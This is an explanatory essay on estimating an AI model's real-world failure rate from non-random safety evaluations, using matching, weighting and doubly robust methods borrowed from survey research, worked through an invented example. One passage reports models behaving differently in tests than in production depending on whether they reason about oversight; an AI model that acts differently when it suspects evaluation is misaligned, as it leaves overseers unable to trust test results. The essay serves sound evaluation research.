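# Estimating deployment safety rates by matching non-random evaluation prompts to real traffic

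## What a deployment failure rate is, and why evaluation prompts do not sample it

The deployment failure rate of an AI model is the share of its real interactions in which the model does a specified unsafe thing, such as helping someone plan a violent crime or inventing the result of a search it never ran. The safety rate is one minus that share. Developers, auditors and regulators want to know this rate, ideally before a model goes on sale, but they usually have only evaluation results. In an evaluation, testers run a set of prompts (single messages or whole conversations) through the model and grade the responses. Most of those prompts were written for the evaluation or picked because they looked difficult, so they are not a random sample of real use.

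One remedy is to match each piece of real traffic with the evaluation prompts that most resemble it and average those prompts' failure rates. Survey researchers use matching to draw conclusions about a whole population from panels of volunteers. How well it can work for AI models depends on how the failure rate is defined and how the evaluation prompts are selected.

### The target

A claim that a model "fails 0.2% of the time" leaves out most of what a reader needs, including the kind of failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. For every 100,000 assistant turns with GPT-5.4, they counted 322.3 cases in which the model presented as true something its own reasoning had marked as untrue, and 3.7 cases in which it gave unsafe help with self-harm.

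Those figures also cover only ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, requests from outside software that calls the model, and any conversation with a file attachment. They say the rates best represent the conversations that remained. A customer-service bot built on the same model receives a different population of prompts, and so has a different failure rate. The product also includes the systems around the model, such as safeguards. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the AI company Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, some external safeguards were switched off. A failure rate from such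 a test does not describe the full product that customers use.

A deployment failure rate also depends on the period in which it is measured. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds that the prompts people send to a deployed model change considerably over time. Williams and colleagues found that, at the median, misbehaviour rates varied more within the life of a single model than from one model to the next, though the most changeable categories varied more between models. OpenAI also edited the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Their data for GPT-5.4 covered about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026, so the rates describe only that fortnight.

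A failure rate depends heavily on whether it counts turns, conversations or users. Suppose a model fails on two turns in every thousand, independently each time. Then about 2% of ten-turn conversations contain a failure, and about 45% of users who send 300 messages see one. In practice, failures cluster in a few conversations and users, which would lower both percentages, but the three rates would still be far apart. Some disclosures mix up these units. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%, drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the per-response rate, which is closer to what users experience.

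The last component is the grader, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Williams and colleagues used another model with fixed instructions as the grader and had it label only the final assistant turn. The grader's definition of failure can change how models compare. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) scores the same outputs three ways, counting harmful responses only, harmful responses plus failures to refuse, and all of those plus gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time, so the ratio between their failure rates changes with the definition.

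Graders also make mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) separates the true criterion for a successful attack from the automated judge that stands in for it, and shows how the judge's errors bias the measured rate. If α is the true failure rate, the measured rate is on average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real failures the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless responses it flags by mistake. When failures are rare, false alarms swamp everything else. Take a true rate of 0.2% and a judge that catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless responses. The measured rate comes out at about 0.69%, more than three times the truth.

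A perfect grader would still leave open the question of which prompts to grade.

### How prompts get into a test

In a probability sample, every member of the population had a known, non-zero chance of selection, though the chances need not be equal. An auditor who deliberately draws medical conversations at ten times the ordinary rate can correct for this by giving each of them a tenth of the weight. In a non-probability sample, the chances are unknown, so the correct weights are unknown too. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, call the unknown selection mechanism the major hurdle in analysing such data. They add that the chances cannot be recovered from the sample alone, without information about the rest of the population. Their examples are web surveys of volunteers, but the same problem applies to evaluation prompts.

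A company with traffic logs can take a probability sample, as Williams and colleagues did by drawing eligible user turns uniformly at random. Researchers usually build evaluation sets in other ways. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare language models. Benchmark creators wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of them, reused items from earlier benchmarks in 42.6%, and generated items with a language model in 31.2% (many did more than one of these). Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and even these sampled from a range of tasks their creators had chosen, which may have little to do with any product's traffic. The review covers tests of every sort, including reasoning and coding. Safety tests are probably further from a random draw than most, since people build them to catch failures.

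In the report on its half of the joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) describes one test whose user messages came from red-teamers, people whose job is to attack a model until it misbehaves. The red-teamers found the messages while working on particular models, and OpenAI then replayed them to other models. A prompt in such a set is there because some model failed on it. OpenAI also says that it keeps making its tests harder to move past those that models pass perfectly, and warns against reading the results as directly representative of real-world misbehaviour.

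Evaluation prompts also come from past failures. In an undated post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI writes that it often builds an evaluation after identifying a failure mode. Choosing prompts this way can greatly raise the raw failure rate. For example, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set contains real prompts that had already led a model to misbehave. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 produced hateful output on 5.7% of the relevant prompts in that set, compared with 0.039% of production turns.

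Volunteered conversations probably err in the opposite direction. WildChat is a public collection of a million chats from people who accepted free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their transcripts published. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that people might keep more sensitive matters out of such a collection.

Kaur tried to measure how much test prompts differ from ordinary use by comparing the text of two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a large chat log. Benchmark prompts had a similarity score of about 0.18 with one another and about 0.057 with the real queries, and a second method of representing text gave nearly the same gap. Kaur notes that the log holds ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attackers' messages.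 This limitation matters less for a rate over all traffic, because most traffic is ordinary use.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, 90% of a chatbot's traffic is ordinary prompts and 10% is sensitive prompts, on subjects such as drugs, weapons or self-harm. An evaluation sample of 20,000 prompts is 20% ordinary and 80% sensitive. The model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts, 1% of sensitive prompts from people without hostile intent, and 10% of sensitive prompts from people with it. People with hostile intent wrote 5% of the sensitive prompts in the traffic and 50% of those in the evaluation sample. Nobody has recorded intent in either the logs or the test set.

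| Kind of prompt | Share of traffic | Share of evaluation sample | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Sensitive, no hostile intent | 9.5% | 40% | 1% |
| Sensitive, hostile intent | 0.5% | 40% | 10% |

Out of 100,000 deployment prompts, the model fails on 90 ordinary prompts, 95 sensitive prompts without hostile intent and 50 sensitive prompts with hostile intent. These 235 failures give a true deployment failure rate of 0.235%. In the evaluation, the model fails on 4, 80 and 800 prompts of these three types, or 884 out of 20,000, so the raw evaluation rate is 4.42%. That is nearly 19 times the true rate, and the actual gap for GPT-5.4's hateful output is larger.

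The hand-picked set has too large a share of sensitive prompts, and too many of those are hostile. Weighting can correct the first problem. If the auditor had drawn 4,000 ordinary and 16,000 sensitive prompts at random from the traffic, weighting the two groups back to 90% and 10% would give a failure rate of 0.235% on average, because about 5% of the sensitive prompts would be hostile, as in the traffic. The hand-picked set has ten times that proportion, and the auditor cannot see this from the records.

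Evaluators who attach any uncertainty to a raw rate usually attach a standard error, the estimated spread of the result over repeated samples drawn in the same way. Many attach none. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed. For a failure rate p on n independent prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.145 percentage points here. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 4.14% to 4.70%. This formula assumes the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and the responses to them tend to go wrong together. Kaur applies the standard correction, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation among their outcomes. Ten prompts per template and a correlation of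 0.1 would raise the standard error to 0.20 points and widen the interval to between 4.03% and 4.81%. The true rate, 0.235%, is far below both intervals. Repeated samples drawn in the same way would all consist of four-fifths sensitive prompts, with half of those hostile, so they would all give rates close to 4.4%.

### Three conditions

We need some notation to state when evaluation results can stand in for deployment. Let X be a prompt's covariates, the features recorded for both evaluation prompts and traffic, such as topic, length, language or tool use. In the example, X takes two values, ordinary and sensitive, and does not include intent. Let Y_e = 1 if the model fails on the prompt in a test, and Y_d = 1 if it fails on the same prompt in real use. In principle every prompt has both outcomes, although testers see Y_e only for the prompts they run. Let S = 1 for prompts in the evaluation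 sample and S = 0 for prompts in deployment traffic. The target is P(Y_d = 1 | S = 0). The raw evaluation rate estimates P(Y_e = 1 | S = 1), which concerns a different outcome on different prompts.

Even a perfect test result provides no evidence about deployment without some assumption linking the test prompts to real traffic. Kaur argues this by supposing that a model fails only on one kind of prompt, which makes up almost none of the test and almost all of the traffic. The model can then pass every test prompt and still fail nearly every user. Three conditions together rule out such cases.

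*Ignorability* requires that, among prompts with the same covariates, inclusion in the evaluation sample is unrelated to whether the model fails on them. In symbols, for every x that occurs in traffic,

P(Y_e = 1 | X = x, S = 1) = P(Y_e = 1 | X = x, S = 0).

The name comes from the literature on missing data, and Chen and colleagues repeat an earlier complaint that it is unfortunate, since the analyst cannot ignore the matter. They state the condition for people who do or do not join a survey, but a hand-written prompt was never in the traffic, so S here marks where a prompt came from. The condition does not hold in the example, because the testers, knowingly or not, favoured hostile prompts. Among sensitive prompts, the model fails on 5.5% of those in the evaluation and would fail on 1.45% of those in traffic. Recording intent and adding it to X would make the condition hold, since within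 each row of the table the failure rate is the same in the evaluation and in traffic.

Choosing prompts because a model failed on them directly violates random sampling. It can make the estimated failure rate too high, but the estimate can also be too low. A developer who trains a model on its known failures may end up with one that refuses the familiar wordings in the test set but still fails when a user paraphrases them.

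*Overlap* requires that every kind of traffic has comparable prompts in the evaluation sample:

P(S = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs in traffic.

The example easily meets the overlap condition, because its test set has thousands of prompts of both recorded kinds. If language is among the covariates, an English-only test set would fail the condition for a chatbot whose users in Nairobi also write in other languages. Evaluators can check overlap on the recorded covariates by counting prompts. They can't check ignorability this way, because it depends on the results that untested traffic prompts would get if someone tested them.

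*No setting effect* requires that meeting a prompt in a test rather than in real use leaves the model's chance of failing on it unchanged:

P(Y_e = 1 | prompt) = P(Y_d = 1 | prompt).

This only needs to hold on average among traffic prompts with the same covariates, so that small effects in opposite directions cancel. The example assumes that it holds, so the table needs only one column of failure rates. In practice, the assumption is doubtful. OpenAI reports in its post on measuring alignment that models that reason a lot about how they are being overseen respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since most people would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test.

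Ignorability and the absence of a setting effect are separate assumptions, though a breach of either makes the test rate differ from the real one. Ignorability concerns which prompts the testers chose, while a setting effect is a difference in how the model responds to the same prompt in testing and in use. An auditor who tested the model on a random sample of real prompts would have no selection problem, but could still get the wrong rate if the model behaved differently because it was being tested. In the example, the model behaves the same in testing and in use, and the raw rate is still wrong by a factor of nineteen because of which prompts the testers chose.

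When all three conditions hold, the target follows from things an evaluator can observe. Start by splitting the deployment rate by covariates:

P(Y_d = 1 | S = 0) = Σ P(X = x | S = 0) × P(Y_d = 1 | X = x, S = 0),

with the sum running over every x in the traffic. If there is no setting effect, Y_e can replace Y_d on the right-hand side. Under ignorability, S = 1 can then replace S = 0 in the last factor, which leaves

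Σ P(X = x | S = 0) × P(Y_e = 1 | X = x, S = 1).

The first factor comes from the traffic logs, and the second is estimated from the graded evaluation. Overlap ensures that the evaluation includes prompts for each x.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do with a figure like 4.42%. Some would adjust it by matching evaluation prompts to traffic on the available covariates. Others distrust the adjusted figure because its standard error does not account for the hostile half of the sensitive prompts or anything else that nobody recorded. Others might keep the adjustment but report a range wide enough to allow for a stated degree of failure in the assumptions. Anyone with access to the logs can sample real traffic instead.

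## The case for matching: similar prompts should fail at similar rates

People who favour adjusting the 4.42% point out that quoting a raw evaluation rate as a deployment rate also requires assuming that the test prompts resemble the traffic in every way that affects failure. Matching requires a weaker assumption, because test prompts and traffic only have to be alike among prompts with the same recorded covariates. The evaluator no longer has to assume that a test of mostly sensitive prompts has the same mix as a chatbot's traffic.

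Matching relies on the idea that similar prompts should fail at similar rates. If a model gives dangerous answers to 3% of an evaluation's questions about combining medicines, it probably gives them to about 3% of users' questions about combining medicines. The evaluator then needs to know how common such questions are in real use, and can find this in the company's logs.

Matching also lets a developer reuse one graded evaluation for several products. If a general chatbot and a customer-service bot run on the same model, the developer can match the same graded responses to each product's traffic and estimate a separate failure rate for each. Nobody has to run the new model on real user messages. An outside auditor could work from a table of topics, lengths and languages that the company had computed from its logs, without reading any conversations. Before a launch, the developer can use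 an earlier model's traffic instead, if people are likely to use the new model in much the same way.

The correction matters because people multiply these rates by the number of queries to project failures in deployment. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* does this with the failure rate in testing. At a million chatbot prompts a day, the raw rate in the invented example would project 44,200 failures a day, but the true figure is 2,350.

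### The procedure

An evaluator must first draw a probability sample of traffic, called the reference sample, from the product and period that the claim concerns. Nobody has to grade this sample. Chen and colleagues describe the same arrangement for surveys, where the reference sample contains people's covariates but not their answers to the question of interest. If the evaluator deliberately sampled some conversations at a higher rate than others, the weights that correct for this also apply to the evaluation prompts matched to those conversations.

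The evaluator then records the same covariates for the evaluation prompts, using the same method. If a classifier labels the traffic by topic but the test writers label their own prompts, "medical" may mean different things in the two sets, and the matches will be worse than they look.

After that comes a rule for what counts as similar. With exact matching, prompts count as similar only if they fall in the same cell, such as English-language medical questions without tool use. This works well for a few categories, but cells multiply quickly, and ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 of them. For numerical covariates, the usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

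d(x, x′) = √[(x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′)],

where x and x′ are the covariates of two prompts and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each covariate varies and how the covariates vary together. The formula puts a prompt's length and the number of earlier turns on a common scale. It also keeps two covariates that nearly duplicate each other from counting twice.

Another option is to match on the propensity score, which reduces all the covariates to one number. The score, e(x) = P(S = 1 | X = x), is the chance that a prompt with covariates x came from the evaluation if the evaluation and traffic prompts were pooled. Evaluation and traffic prompts with the same score have the same distribution of covariates, so matching on the score balances all the covariates on average. The evaluator has to estimate the score, typically with a logistic regression. *Matching on the Estimated Propensity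 Score* (Abadie and Imbens, 2016) proves that estimating the score changes the sampling variance of the matched result, and derives adjustments for it.

Evaluators can also match on the text itself. An embedding model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers already use a prompt's nearest neighbours, the prompts with the most similar lists, to look for failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compares rules for predicting which prompts that drew no unsafe response in five tries would fail with more. One rule ranks each prompt by the share of known failures among its 20 nearest neighbours.

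The evaluator must also choose how many neighbours to match to each traffic prompt. One neighbour gives the closest match, while several give a steadier average but include less similar prompts. *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Abadie and Imbens, 2004) studies this choice for social programmes, where researchers match people who received a treatment with people who did not. Here, traffic prompts correspond to the treated people and evaluation prompts to the untreated. With one continuous covariate and a large sample, using one neighbour makes the variance less than 50% higher than the best achievable, and using five makes it less than 10% higher.

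Letting an evaluation prompt serve as a match more than once usually makes sense. In the invented example, a reference sample of 10,000 would contain about 9,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 sensitive ones, but the evaluation has only 4,000 ordinary prompts. Without reuse, 5,000 ordinary traffic prompts would have to be matched to sensitive evaluation prompts, and the matched failure rate would be 3.34%, not much better than the raw one. Abadie and Imbens favour reuse because it gives closer matches and lets the analyst match every unit, so the result still applies to the whole population.

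Some traffic prompts have no close neighbour in the evaluation. Analysts often set a maximum distance, called a caliper, and drop any pair that exceeds it. This removes bad matches, but it also narrows the target population to traffic that has close matches in the evaluation. Suppose the evaluator in the example had banned reuse, insisted on exact matches and dropped the 5,000 leftover ordinary prompts. The remaining sample would be 20% sensitive instead of 10%, and the matched rate of 1.18% would describe a different mix of prompts from the one the chatbot receives.

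A caliper is more likely to remove unusual traffic, such as conversations in rare languages or long sessions with many tools, and a model may well fail more often on that traffic. If the removed traffic is 5% of the total and fails at a rate of 4%, while the rest fails at 0.3%, the matched estimate leaves out about two-fifths of all failures. Evaluators who use a caliper should state how much traffic it removed and what that traffic was like. They can also put bounds on its failure rate.

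Before looking at outcomes, the evaluator checks balance, which is how closely the matched evaluation prompts resemble the reference sample on the covariates. A common measure is the difference between the two samples' averages for a covariate, divided by its standard deviation. Averages can agree even when few pairs do, for example when the traffic consists of very short and very long prompts and the matches are all of medium length. It therefore helps to compare each covariate's spread too, and how often combinations such as long prompts in Spanish occur. When balance is poor, the evaluator can change the distance or the caliper and match again. Even good balance on the recorded covariates cannot confirm ignorability.

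The last step is to average the neighbours' outcomes. With n traffic prompts and M neighbours each, the matched failure rate is

(1/n) Σᵢ (1/M) Σ_{j in J(i)} Yⱼ = Σⱼ [K(j)/(nM)] Yⱼ,

where J(i) is the set of neighbours of traffic prompt i, Yⱼ is 1 if the model failed on evaluation prompt j and 0 if not, and K(j) is the number of times prompt j served as a match. The right-hand side shows that matching is a form of weighting. A prompt that resembles a lot of traffic counts many times, and one that resembles none has a weight of zero.

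A few responses per prompt are usually enough to estimate the average failure rate across prompts, but too few to estimate any one prompt's rate well. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation* ran 5,694 prompts on two models, first five times each and then, separately, 150 times each. For the model that failed more often, the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554, while the share of unsafe responses rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%. Extra runs are most useful on prompts with a large K(j), because one unlucky response there is counted many times.

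### Why the average should equal the deployment rate

Under the three conditions, the deployment rate equals the evaluation's failure rate at each x, averaged over the traffic. Matching estimates that average one traffic prompt at a time, but a neighbour's covariates, x*, are seldom exactly x. It therefore also relies on

P(Y_e = 1 | X = x*, S = 1) ≈ P(Y_e = 1 | X = x, S = 1).

Overlap allows a close x* to exist, but the approximation also requires similar prompts to fail at similar rates. Jackman and Rivers (2008), in *How to Use the Internet for Election Surveys*, state this assumption precisely as Lipschitz continuity. In this setting, it means that for some constant L, the failure rates at two covariate values never differ by more than L times the distance between them. The assumption concerns average rates among prompts with given covariates, so a jailbreak that turns a refusal into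 a full answer by changing one word does not contradict it, as long as such prompts are about equally common at x and x*.

### What matching does to the 4.42%

In the example, the only recorded covariate is whether a prompt is ordinary or sensitive, so all matches are exact. Matching the 9,000 ordinary traffic prompts to the 4,000 ordinary evaluation prompts uses each evaluation prompt 2.25 times on average. Matching the 1,000 sensitive traffic prompts to the 16,000 sensitive evaluation prompts uses each evaluation prompt 0.0625 times on average. The evaluation's 4 ordinary failures then count as 9, and its 880 sensitive failures count as 55. The estimated failure rate is therefore 64 in 10,000, or 0.64%.

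The true rate is 0.235%. Matching removes about 90% of the error in the raw rate, but the estimate is still 2.7 times the true rate. All the remaining error comes from the sensitive prompts, on which the model fails 5.5% of the time in the evaluation and would fail 1.45% of the time in traffic.

Defenders of matching would answer that the evaluator should record more. Even a rough indicator of intent would help. Suppose a classifier uses wording to flag 80% of the sensitive prompts written with hostile intent, but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 13.5% of the sensitive prompts in the traffic and 45% of those in the evaluation. Matching on the flag as well would lower the estimate to 0.44%, halving the remaining error.

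The weights also make the estimate fragile. One ordinary failure moves it as much as 36 sensitive ones, and the evaluation contains only four. If the graders had found eight ordinary failures, the estimate would have been 0.73%. An evaluator who planned to match would have done better to write more ordinary prompts, even though such prompts seldom reveal anything interesting about the model.

### The precedent in polling

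Matching came to surveys from observational research. According to a 2013 task-force report by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), researchers had used sample matching in observational studies for many years before others advocated it for opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to answer surveys. Chen and colleagues trace the panel version to a 2007 paper by Douglas Rivers of Stanford University.

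In the method Jackman and Rivers describe, a pollster recruits a large panel, draws a random target sample from a list that covers the population, and finds the closest panel member for each person in that sample. The list might come from voter files and consumer databases, which hold a lot of information about people who have never answered a poll. An AI evaluator can use traffic logs as the list.

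They applied the method to a 2006 election study run by 37 universities, with a target sample of 37,000 people and a panel of 129,000. The pollsters matched panel members to the target sample on age, race, gender, education, income, marital status, party and ideology. Their estimates had smaller errors than that year's telephone polls, although Rivers also worked at Polimetrix, the company that ran the panel.

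Even a panel of that size had too few people in some groups, especially older minority members with little education. The matches were imperfect, so the pollsters weighted the matched sample afterwards, but with much smaller weights than they would have needed without matching. Rivers (2013), in *Using Web Survey Panels to Estimate Population Characteristics*, gives these smaller weights as a reason to match before interviewing anyone. When a sample differs greatly from the population, weights above ten are common, and pollsters often trim them arbitrarily. An evaluator with a large bank of prompts could likewise match first, then run and grade only the matched prompts. In the example, that means about 1,000 of the 16,000 sensitive prompts.

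Jackman and Rivers also answered critics who trusted only random samples. Telephone polls began with random numbers, but over short polling periods only 15–20% of people responded. They saw no logical difference between people who decline to answer and people who choose to join a panel, because the selection probabilities are unknown in both cases. Chatbot logs have the same problem to a lesser degree. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations at random, but only from users who had let OpenAI use their data.

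### The cost of many covariates

Matching on more covariates can make ignorability more believable, but each new continuous covariate makes close matches harder to find. Abadie and Imbens prove that with N potential matches and k continuous covariates, the distance to the nearest match shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/k). Halving that distance takes about 2ᵏ times as many prompts, because a neighbourhood half as wide in every direction has 1/2ᵏ of the volume.

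| Continuous covariates | Increase in evaluation prompts that halves the distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 times |
| 5 | 32 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 1,048,576 times |

With 20 covariates, an evaluator who has 20,000 prompts would need about 21 billion to halve the typical distance.

If failure rates vary smoothly, even a distant match adds only limited error, and errors in different directions partly cancel. When the traffic lies well inside the region that the evaluation covers, and under some further smoothness conditions, Abadie and Imbens show that the average bias shrinks at least as fast as N^(−2/k). In 20 dimensions, halving the bias would take about a thousand times as many prompts, rather than a million times as many. Halving the sampling error takes only four times as many, so the bias can become the larger part of the error as a dataset grows. Viel, Truquet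 and Yamane (2025), in *Convergence rate for Nearest Neighbour matching*, warn of the same problem with more than two covariates. They also relax the requirement that the target population lie strictly inside the region covered by the matches, which is useful because real traffic probably reaches the edges of any test set.

The usual confidence interval ignores this bias. That is justified, according to Abadie and Imbens, if the pool of matches grows faster than n^(k/2), where n is the number of units to match. As a rough guide, 1,000 traffic prompts and four continuous covariates call for a pool well above a million. (A smaller traffic sample meets the condition more easily, but only because its larger sampling error hides the bias.)

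Categories such as language or topic do not count towards k, because matches on them become exact with enough data. In a small evaluation, however, many combinations of categories will contain no prompts, and inexact matches on a category cause the same problem as inexact matches on a number. For text embeddings, k is nominally in the hundreds or thousands. The effective number of dimensions is probably much smaller, because real prompts do not fill the whole space, but the evaluator does not know how much smaller. The evaluator can work around this by grouping the embeddings into a few hundred clusters and treating the cluster as a category, which gives exact matches on a coarser description of each prompt.

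Regression can remove some of the bias. Abadie and Imbens (2011), in *Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, fit a model μ̂(x) of how the outcome depends on the covariates and use it to adjust each neighbour's outcome for the remaining gap. In the present notation, the outcome assigned to traffic prompt i becomes

(1/M) Σ_{j in J(i)} [Yⱼ + μ̂(xᵢ) − μ̂(xⱼ)].

For instance, a 2,000-word traffic prompt might have a 1,500-word neighbour. If the regression shows the failure rate rising by 0.1 percentage points for every 500 words, the evaluator adds 0.1 percentage points to the neighbour's result. With this correction, the error shrinks at the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size, regardless of the number of covariates. In a small simulation using data from a job-training programme, Abadie and Imbens found that the corrected version performed well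 against both simple matching and regression.

*Large Sample Properties of Matching for Balance* (2019) points out that the faster rate depends on a correctly specified regression. This is a worry for safety evaluations because failures are rare, and four ordinary failures are far too few to show how the failure rate depends on length. The paper also studies an alternative, choosing the matched set so that its covariate averages agree with the target's, without requiring each pair to be close. It finds that this method can be asymptotically optimal in cases where nearest-neighbour matching is not.

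### Standard errors after matching

Reuse makes the standard error harder to calculate. For a fixed set of traffic prompts, the sampling variance of the matched rate is

(1/n²) Σⱼ [K(j)/M]² σ²(xⱼ),

where σ²(xⱼ) is the variance of outcomes among prompts like j. Because of the square, one evaluation prompt that serves as a match 100 times adds as much variance as 10,000 similar prompts that each serve once. An evaluator who treats the matched prompts as n separate observations will report too small a standard error.

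Many researchers instead use the bootstrap, which redraws the data many times with replacement and measures how much the result varies. Abadie and Imbens (2006) show in *On the Failure of the Bootstrap for Matching Estimators* that the ordinary bootstrap does not work for matching with a fixed number of neighbours, even with a single covariate and no bias. Each redraw omits about 37% of the evaluation prompts and duplicates others, so prompts are reused in a different pattern than in the real data.

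They calculated the bootstrap's error exactly for a simple case. On average, the bootstrap variance is 74% too high when the sample to be matched is tiny compared with the pool of matches, 19% too high when the two are the same size, and 17% too low when the sample is many times larger than the pool. AI evaluators are most likely to be in the last situation, since logged traffic is plentiful and graded prompts are expensive. Their standard errors would then be about 9% too small.

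Abadie and Imbens recommend either their own variance formula, which estimates σ² by matching evaluation prompts with one another, or subsampling, which redraws smaller samples. *Bootstrap inference of matching estimators for average treatment effects* (2015) instead proposes a "wild" bootstrap that resamples regression residuals. It also works with several covariates after the bias correction. All of these methods measure only sampling error.

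### Weighting and modelling instead of pairing

An evaluator can use the same covariates without pairing any prompts. Propensity weighting multiplies each evaluation outcome by how much more common that kind of prompt is in the traffic than in the evaluation. With N evaluation prompts and n traffic prompts, Bayes' rule gives this weight as

w(x) = P(X = x | S = 0) / P(X = x | S = 1) = [(1 − e(x)) / e(x)] × (N/n).

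In the example, this ratio is 4.5 for ordinary prompts and 0.125 for sensitive ones. The number of times matching uses a prompt, suitably scaled, roughly estimates the ratio. *Estimation based on nearest neighbor matching* (2021) develops this connection and shows that, under certain conditions, bias-corrected matching reaches the lowest possible variance if the number of neighbours grows with the sample size.

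Chen and colleagues warn that pooling two samples in this way gives the wrong propensity scores when the non-probability sample is part of the population, as web panellists are part of the public. They instead estimate the true inclusion probabilities, using the reference sample's survey weights to represent the rest of the population. That method would suit chats that a product's own users volunteer. For hand-written prompts, which have no inclusion probability, the evaluator needs only the ratio w(x).

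The evaluator could instead fit an outcome model to the graded prompts, use it to predict the failure probability of each traffic prompt, and average the predictions. Chen and colleagues treat nearest-neighbour matching as related to this approach, because both fill in a missing outcome for every member of the reference sample. Matching uses the real outcome of a similar case rather than a regression's fitted value.

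A doubly robust estimator combines an outcome model with weights:

(1/n) Σᵢ μ̂(xᵢ) + (1/N) Σⱼ w(xⱼ) [Yⱼ − μ̂(xⱼ)].

The first sum is the outcome model's average prediction over the traffic, and the second is its average error on the evaluation prompts, weighted to resemble the traffic. If the outcome model is right, those errors average zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the second sum cancels any bias in the first. The evaluator therefore needs only the outcome model or the weights to be right. Chen and colleagues build estimators of this type for survey data and apply them to a non-probability sample from the Pew Research Center.

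All of these methods need ignorability. In the example, matching, weighting, outcome modelling and the doubly robust combination all give exactly 0.64%, because each applies the evaluation's 5.5% failure rate to the sensitive tenth of the traffic. Double robustness protects against a mistake in how the evaluator models the recorded covariates, but not against leaving intent out of those covariates.

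Two papers from 2026 apply these tools to the evaluation of AI models. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate how a fixed prediction model will perform on a new population, using partly labelled data from an old population and only covariates from the new one. An earlier decision determined which of the old cases have labels, as would happen if human graders looked only at responses that an automated filter had flagged. Their doubly robust method corrects for both the selective labelling and the change in population. In experiments on intensive-care records, it tracked the true error more accurately than methods that corrected for only one of them. The theory allows any model, including a language model that assigns scores, but the experiments tested hospital predictions, which are very different from a chatbot's rare unsafe answers.

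Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) study language models directly in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*. They assume that a small random subset of test items has reliable grades and that all items have easily obtained signals, such as another model's verdicts. Even if these signals are biased, they reduce the noise in each category's estimated score without changing what it estimates. One version of the method weights the categories by their frequency in deployment. Zhang and colleagues support that version only with theory. Their experiments test the scores for individual categories, on eight benchmarks that mostly cover knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.

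Both papers assume that outcomes depend on the covariates in the same way in the test data and in deployment. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that they cannot test this directly with the data they use. Rivers told survey researchers, "Ignorability is an assumption—there are no guarantees!" He added that a probability sample with the same covariates makes a test possible. For an AI model, that means running it on a random sample of real traffic and grading its responses.

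## The case for distrust: a standard error does not contain selection bias

The matched estimate in the invented example, 0.64%, has a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from 0.54% to 0.74%. The true rate, 0.235%, is far below that interval, even though the evaluator calculated the interval correctly.

*Propensity Score Propagation* (Heng, Shen and Guo, 2026) describes design-based inference as treating every unit's outcome as fixed and attributing all randomness to the procedure that selected the units. A 95% interval then means that if someone repeated that procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This makes sense when an auditor picks turns from a log with a random-number generator. When testers write difficult prompts, there is no known procedure to repeat, so a strict design-based statistician would say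 that the 95% has no meaning for deployment.

### Variance and squared bias

The usual measure of an estimate's total error is its mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. Let r be the true rate, r̂ the estimate, and E the average over repeated samples. Adding and subtracting E(r̂) inside the square gives

E[(r̂ − r)²] = E[(r̂ − E(r̂))²] + [E(r̂) − r]²,

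because the cross term averages zero. The right-hand side is the variance plus the squared bias. A standard error estimates the square root of the variance. Its formula uses only the spread of the graded outcomes, so it contains no information about the distance between E(r̂) and r.

In the example, the bias is 0.405 percentage points. The squared bias is about 0.164 squared percentage points and the variance is about 0.0026, so bias makes up 98% of the mean squared error.

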